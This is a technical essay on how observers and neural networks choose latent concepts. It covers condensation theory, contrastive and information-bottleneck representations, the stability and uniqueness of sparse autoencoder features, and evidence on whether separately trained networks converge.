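*Elementary Condensation* points out that Alice's notebooks at or above a given set of tags, taken together, contain the same information as Bob's, though Alice and Bob may divide it among the notebooks differently. Suppose both keep the topic of the three words in a shared notebook. Alice's notebook for the first word contains one further bit, while Bob's contains the full word. Those two notebooks differ, but they contain the same information once each is combined with the topic notebook.

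The proof uses the same reasoning as the one for natural latents. Alice has tagged some notebooks for both question 1 and question 2. In a perfect condensation, the answer to either question is enough to work out what these shared notebooks contain. Bob's notebooks for question 1 give the first answer and his notebooks for question 2 give the second, so either pile is enough to work out the contents of Alice's shared notebooks. In a perfect condensation, Bob's two piles share no information beyond what is in the notebooks that belong to both, so those notebooks alone must be enough to work out what Alice's shared notebooks contain.

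With imperfect scores, this step leaves an error. If W stands for Alice's shared notebooks, Z₁ and Z₂ for Bob's two piles, and Z₁₂ for the notebooks in both piles,

H(W | Z₁₂) ≤ H(W | Z₁) + H(W | Z₂) + I(Z₁;Z₂ | Z₁₂)

Longer lists of tags require repeating the step, and each repetition adds error. Eisenstat's general theorem reduces this error by allowing a comparison with a slightly larger collection of Bob's notebooks, so as to include information he has filed under neighbouring tags.

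The desk that answers questions about colour, time and grue shows how large the error can be. Suppose Alice keeps notebooks for colour and time, and Bob keeps notebooks for grue and time. Alice's colour notebook and Bob's grue notebook are both tagged for the colour and grue questions. These two notebooks are independent, so Alice and Bob disagree by one bit about what belongs under those tags. The inequality allows exactly this much disagreement, because the only notebook Bob fetches for the grue question contains no information about colour. They disagree this much even though each desk wastes only one bit, on one set of questions.

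### The shared list of questions

These theorems assume that Alice and Bob start with the same given variables. *Condensation and relevance* describes a hoped-for argument that observers who agree on something like the readings of scientific instruments will, under further assumptions, also share many abstract concepts. The observers only have to agree that the given variables exist, not on every question about them.

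The guarantee does not hold without a shared list. If Alice's visitors never ask about grue and Bob's never ask about time, both desks can have perfect condensations with different notebooks, and neither has made a mistake. *Elementary Condensation* similarly notes that treating each word position in a text as a given variable leads to different concepts than treating each phrase or section as one.

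According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer a theory of what observers have in common. But Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct, apart from differences in how they are written. These views are easier to reconcile if "correct" means correct for a given list of questions.

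In 2026 Gillen and Chiang showed that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation. The latent variable goes into a notebook with all the tags, and each given variable gets a notebook of its own for whatever remains. Approximate natural latents give approximate condensations, with errors from both mediation and redundancy.

Going the other way, from a condensation to a natural latent, is harder because a condensation can have intermediate levels. Suppose each of the three words is in red or blue ink, and the first two always match while the third is independent. Topic is no longer a natural latent over the three words, because it doesn't explain why the first two have the same ink. Topic and shared ink colour together explain all the correlations, but the third word doesn't reveal the shared colour. A condensation can store the topic in one notebook and the shared colour in another,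 tagged only for the first two words. Gillen and Chiang show that collecting all the notebooks with more than one tag gives a latent variable that meets the looser redundancy condition. Here, any two of the words reveal both the topic and the shared colour. Meeting the stricter condition requires almost no structure at the intermediate levels.

### Dice and random walks

Two observers can still agree under almost perfect condensation, Eisenstat's weaker condition. How closely they agree depends on how well separated their latent variables are, meaning how much any two latent variables differ in which given variables they contribute to.

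In Eisenstat's example of totals from pairs of biased dice, suppose someone rolls every pair of 20 dice 100 times. Each die contributes to 1,900 totals and shares only 100 of them with any other die, so the dice are well separated. If Alice and Bob both find almost perfect condensations with this property, their latent variables should match one to one, and both will have a variable for each die. But if the red and green dice were always rolled together, the tags would not distinguish them, and they would count as a single latent variable.

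If only Alice's latent variables are well separated, Bob's should fall into groups that each match one of hers. If neither set is well separated, we can conclude only that a few of Bob's variables determine each of Alice's, and vice versa.

A random walk is an example of this weakest kind of agreement. Someone tosses a coin 16 times and takes a step right for heads and left for tails. Alice organises the walk by recording the position after 8 steps, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. She starts with the midpoint because, once its position is known, the first half of the walk gives no further information about the second. Any other time near the middle divides the walk in the same way, and Bob starts with the position after 7 steps.

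Alice's midpoint has an entropy of about 2.54 bits. Bob records the position after 7 steps, which leaves 1 bit of Alice's midpoint unknown because the eighth step could have gone either way. If he also records the position after 9 steps, the uncertainty falls to half a bit on average. He can reconstruct her variable fairly well from a few of his own, but none of his is the same as hers. Nothing about the walk makes step 8 a better place to divide it than step 7, so neither observer has a reason to change.

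Eisenstat expects similar difficulties with pictures of ordinary objects, such as a tree. One latent variable might describe the tree's position and rough shape, and another the details of one branch. If the branch is small, an observer can work out the rough shape from points scattered over the rest of the tree, so the two variables are easy to separate. If the branch is a large part of the tree, nobody can estimate the tree's shape without looking at the branch, and it is unclear which information belongs to the tree and which to the branch. Two observers could then agree about everything in the picture and still divide it into different concepts.

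## Concepts in learned models

Engineers choose the variables a neural network predicts when they choose its training target, but they often reuse the network for another task. Meng and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to recognise targets in radar images and later has to detect changes in a scene. Two networks can recognise targets equally well but differ in how much they record about the scene's layout, so their recognition scores don't show which will be better at the new task.

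A network that reached the coarsest sufficient partition for its first task would have the simplest representation for that task, but the representation might be useless for the next task.

### Information that training discards

Contrastive learning trains a network without labelled examples. A program takes two views of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph, and adjusts the network so that its representation of each view gives as much information as possible about the other. Each view is the variable to be predicted from the other.

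Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, prove that this can discard what a later task needs. If the two views are the picture and the sound of a video, what they share may be enough to identify a person but not to track an object across the screen. Let z be the smallest representation of the first view, v₁, that keeps everything it shares with the second view, v₂, and let T be the variable that the later task has to predict. Then

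I(v₁;T) = I(z;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂)

The left side is the information about T in the first view, and the last term is the part that z has lost. Suppose the first view shows a number from 0 to 7, and the second shows only a lamp that is on when the number is odd. The views share one bit, so z records only whether the number is odd or even. If the later task is to say whether the number is at least four, z contains no information about the answer, even though the first view fully determines it.

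As a remedy, Wang and colleagues also reward the network for keeping information about its input, for example by making it reconstruct the input from the representation. They report that this improved three well-known contrastive methods at later tasks such as image classification and object detection. Nobody knows the later task during training, though, so the extra information may not be useful for it.

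Real networks may keep much more information than the minimum. The networks trained to name biological families, for instance, still contained much of the species information they started with. The equation gives the information a network loses if training removes all that its target allows.

### Who reads the representation

Wang and colleagues' analysis assumes that the information in a representation is in the most suitable form. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, had already dropped this assumption. They start with the set V of prediction rules that a reader of the representation can use, and measure only the information those rules can extract:

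I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min E[−log₂ f(Y|Z)]

Here Z is the representation, Y is the predicted variable, and the minimum is over the rules f in V. If V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the mutual information. Suppose instead that Z consists of two fair coins, Y is whether they differ, and the reader can only base a probability on a weighted sum of the coins. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information is 0 because no weighted sum does better than always giving a probability of one half.

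The decodable information bottleneck looks for a representation from which some rule in V predicts the label as well as possible, but no rule in V can separate examples with the same label. The second requirement is meant to prevent memorising, since a rule that can tell one cat photograph from another might fit the training photographs one at a time and then fail on new ones. Dubois and colleagues prove that when both requirements hold exactly, and the input determines the label, any rule in V that fits the training data best also does as well as possible on new data.

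To test this, they trained networks on small photographs and then searched for the classifier that fitted the training photographs but did worst on new ones. The table gives the log loss on new photographs, where lower is better. (Dropout means randomly switching off parts of the network during training.)

| How they trained the representation | Worst classifier | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
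| No special measures | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| An approximation to the ordinary information bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck for a more powerful reader | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Decodable bottleneck for the actual reader | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Representations worked best when they were designed for the model that would use them. In a separate test, a representation designed for a much more powerful model was the worst choice for a weak one, because the weak model couldn't extract the answer. The practical benefit is smaller than the table suggests. Dubois and colleagues found that their method did slightly worse than dropout under ordinary training conditions.

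### Reusing a representation for a set of tasks

Meng and colleagues' 2026 theory replaces the single later task with a stated set of future tasks. A network needs to keep only the distinctions made by the coarsest partition that is sufficient for the whole set. The theory also requires that a single reader be able to interpret all the records.

The date "3/4" shows why the form of a record matters, because it means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. If clerks in both cities add dates to the same file, anyone who knows which clerk wrote an entry can recover its date, but no single rule for reading the dates works for the whole file.

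In the theory, E(x) is the set of forms in which the representation of an input x might reach the reader. One reader can perform a task h without error exactly when, for any two inputs a and b that could occur,

if E(a) and E(b) have a form in common, then h(a) = h(b)

A network can break this rule by giving a and b the same representation, which erases the distinction between them. It can also give them different representations that look the same to the reader because the convention has changed, as with the two meanings of "3/4".

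Meng and colleagues compared networks trained only on a source task with networks that also had to keep a chosen set of distinctions recoverable. After training, they froze each network, removed its output layer, and trained a new reader for each later task on 1 to 16 examples per category. In nine matched pairs trained on a standard collection of photographs in 100 classes, source-task scores differed by only 0.0036 on average. On later tasks, the networks that had kept the chosen distinctions scored 0.1718 higher.

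The ranking reversed when the later tasks needed other distinctions. With computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, every network got the source task completely right. On new tasks unrelated to the chosen distinctions, the networks without the extra training target scored 0.641 and those with it scored 0.604, and the networks without it scored higher in all five pairs. So the extra target had not improved the representation in general.

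Much of the advantage also disappeared when the reader had plenty of examples. On tasks that used the chosen distinctions, the gain was 0.17 with few examples and 0.02 with all of them, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the ordinary networks had mostly kept the distinctions but had made them hard to learn from few examples.

In another experiment, Meng and colleagues isolated the problem of form by scrambling the coordinates of one frozen representation in ways that someone who knew the scrambling could undo exactly.

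| Convention for the coordinates | Score on later tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 |
| One scrambling for all images | 0.410 |
| Two different scramblings | 0.345 |
| Four | 0.268 |
| Eight | 0.184 |
| A different one for every image | 0.015 |

Undoing the scrambling restored the score to 0.410 in every case. Measuring the entropy of a record does not reveal this kind of failure, because nothing is missing from the record.

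### Dictionaries of features

Researchers who want to understand a trained network must also choose which variables their description of it should predict. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single position in a list often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a better set of categories. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions in the space of activations. The dictionary's entries are latent variables, which researchers call features.

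The first half of the sparse autoencoder, the encoder, chooses a few features for each token and gives each an amount. The second half, the decoder, adds up the chosen directions in those amounts to reconstruct the activations. If h is the original list and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on active features)

The predicted variables here are all the numbers in h, and the loss is squared error. The penalty limits how many features are active at once, and some versions fix that number instead of using a penalty. Neither the loss nor the limit on active features depends on the questions a researcher will later ask about the model.

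*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the effect with objects that are red, green or blue, and round, square or triangular. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty counts only active features, so it favours the larger dictionary. If it also counted stored features, it would favour the larger dictionary only when the penalty per active feature was more than three times the penalty per stored feature. The larger dictionary is also less convenient for detecting blue objects, which requires checking three features instead of one.

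Something similar happens in real models. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some features improved the reconstruction because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, 657 features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary contained, and some of these combined several of its features.

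Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, to see whether the dictionary's features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When another language model matched descriptions of the parts to one of five features, it chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the division is incomplete. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task, but say they can't yet identify which size a given task needs.

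A sparse autoencoder's design also affects which concepts it finds. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), each design assumes that concepts have a particular geometry and can miss concepts that lack it.

 

A dictionary can represent a continuous concept such as hue with a few features that together cover the whole colour wheel, or with many features that each cover a narrow range of hues. Using a few broad features makes it easier to compare two hues, while using many narrow ones makes it easier to detect a particular hue, such as turquoise. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that real dictionaries mix the two methods, so that a continuous concept is scattered across many features and hard to recognise from any one of them.

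### Whether a dictionary is unique

Two dictionaries trained in the same way on the same model can learn different features, which suggests that the model has no single correct list of concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary, judged by both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% of about 131,000 were shared.

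In a comparison of nine feature dictionaries for the language model Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, so a single dictionary misses concepts that another would find. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of GPT-2 with different starting values. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Their test for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the decoder directions. The table compares three designs. One penalises the total amount of active features, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and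 JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total amount | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable design also gives the least accurate reconstruction. More training doesn't remove the instability, since about 8% of the features in the TopK design were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

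Unstable features usually matter less for reconstruction. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them as stable features, but this still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. A feature that contributes little to reconstruction and next-word prediction could still be important for another purpose.

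The unstable features differ from one dictionary to the next, but together they cover much the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen, using artificial data made from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each dictionary divided the plane differently, much as Alice divided the random walk at step 8 and Bob divided it at step 7.

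Even with a fixed dictionary, a point may have more than one description. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each description may use two of them. The point (3, 1) is then 3(1, 0) + (0, 1), but it is also 2(1, 1) + (1, −1). In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses all the features has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

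Uniqueness requires further conditions. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a description with at most m active features is unique if no set of 2m or fewer directions contains one that can be built from the others. In the example, any direction can be built from two others but not from one, so descriptions with one active feature are unique, while descriptions with two may not be. Nelson and colleagues show that a weaker condition, which covers only the combinations of features that occur, makes descriptions nearly unique.

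They also assume that no two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that do. The same difficulty arises in Eisenstat's theory for the red and green dice that players always roll together.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's features have stabilized. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Someone who wants to publish a list of the model's concepts therefore needs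 to train on more data than someone who only needs to reconstruct activations.

### Whether dictionaries help with a stated task

A dictionary that isn't unique can still be useful, and researchers can test this by comparing it with simpler methods on a chosen task. The results so far are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues used the features of Gemma-2-9B to classify text. The features' apparent advantage shrank when the comparison included a better classifier that used the activations directly. The survey notes that studies with more favourable results used different features, classifiers and baselines, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

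In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them a lower priority. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour. Both could be right, since classifying text and steering a model are different tasks.

Convincing feature labels are weak evidence that a dictionary has found something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the resulting features were stable, but automatically generated labels for the features could still score well.

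A more direct approach is to include the task in the dictionary's training. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features while preserving different information. For each of a range of targets, Deshpande therefore fits the best linear predictor from the original activations and another from the reconstruction, and adds a second penalty for the difference between their predictions. Researchers can weight the targets by importance.

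As a simplified case, suppose the description has room for only one of two independent directions, and the first has nine times the variance of the second. Minimising squared error always means keeping the first. With a suitable setting of Deshpande's measure, the penalty is 0.81 for losing the first and 0.25 for losing the second, each multiplied by the weight of the targets that depend on that direction. The description should therefore keep the second direction if its targets have more than 3.24 times the weight of the first direction's targets.

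In tests on artificial data, stating the important targets reduced the error in predicting them by 25% without worsening the reconstruction. On GPT-2, Deshpande gave all targets equal weight and reduced the average error by about 11%, again without worsening the reconstruction. About two-thirds of randomly chosen targets became noticeably easier to predict, but some became harder.

The improvement didn't carry over to every use. When Deshpande put the new reconstructions into GPT-2, the model did about as well on ordinary text as with standard ones, but worse on a test of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. On a Pythia model, the new dictionary was also no better at capturing labelled concepts in a few features. We shouldn't expect a dictionary trained to preserve linear predictions to produce neater concepts as well, because its training target doesn't reward them.

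### Whether different networks converge

Separately trained networks seem to learn similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming across different architectures and kinds of data, but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

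How much networks' representations converge depends on the measure. The main evidence comes from neighbour overlap. Researchers give two networks the same items, find each item's nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many are the same. This measure can miss large differences in distance. If one network places four items at 0, 1, 3 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 1,000, every item has the same neighbours in the same order in both networks.

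*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in a measure of overall similarity largely disappeared, so the paper limits the hypothesis to local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed this growth because of how it handles the highest score among a network's layers. On this account, the evidence supports agreement about neighbours but leaves open whether models agree on the whole arrangement.

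Some of the similarity may also have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, so architecture alone must produce a good deal of similarity. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the shared statistics of language. It also found that the models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

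*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics formed clear clusters in three of four models, but less obvious synonyms did so in only one. This would be expected if the models had mainly learned which words tend to appear together. The paper leaves the question open because particular architectures and training methods tend to go with particular kinds of data.

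Most of these networks learn from text and photographs that people made, about things people can see and thought worth recording. Even a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text therefore predict many of the same variables. The theorems about Alice and Bob also start from shared variables, so they would lead us to expect convergence under these conditions. This convergence gives us reason to hope that models trained on human data contain familiar concepts, but it is much weaker evidence about models trained on something else.

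It also can't settle Soto's worry that a model with unusual goals would form unusual concepts. The closest evidence here is from Meng and colleagues, who show only that changing a small network's training target changes which distinctions are easy to use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to take account of what representations are used for. One useful test would compare networks that learn about the same things but predict very different variables.

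### What to state when choosing concepts

A researcher who describes a model with a set of concepts should state which variables the description has to predict, such as the model's activations, its next word, or whether it is about to give a false answer. A set of concepts that predicts activations well may predict false answers badly, so a reader can't judge the concepts without knowing what they were meant to predict.

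The researcher should also state the losses, especially when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. One candidate marks a kind of punctuation, is active on one token in 10, and reduces the squared error by 1 each time it is active. The other marks dangerous requests, is active on one token in 10,000, and reduces the error by 100 each time. The average reduction is 0.1 for the punctuation feature and 0.01 for the dangerous-request feature, so ordinary training favours the punctuation feature. The dangerous-request feature is better if errors on dangerous requests count more than ten times as much as other errors.

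The limits on lookup include how many features the dictionary stores, how many are active at once, and what the reader can do with them. A person checking a transcript might manage a few labelled features per sentence, and would want "dangerous request" to be one of them. A program can combine thousands of activations with a weighted sum and may not need a dictionary.
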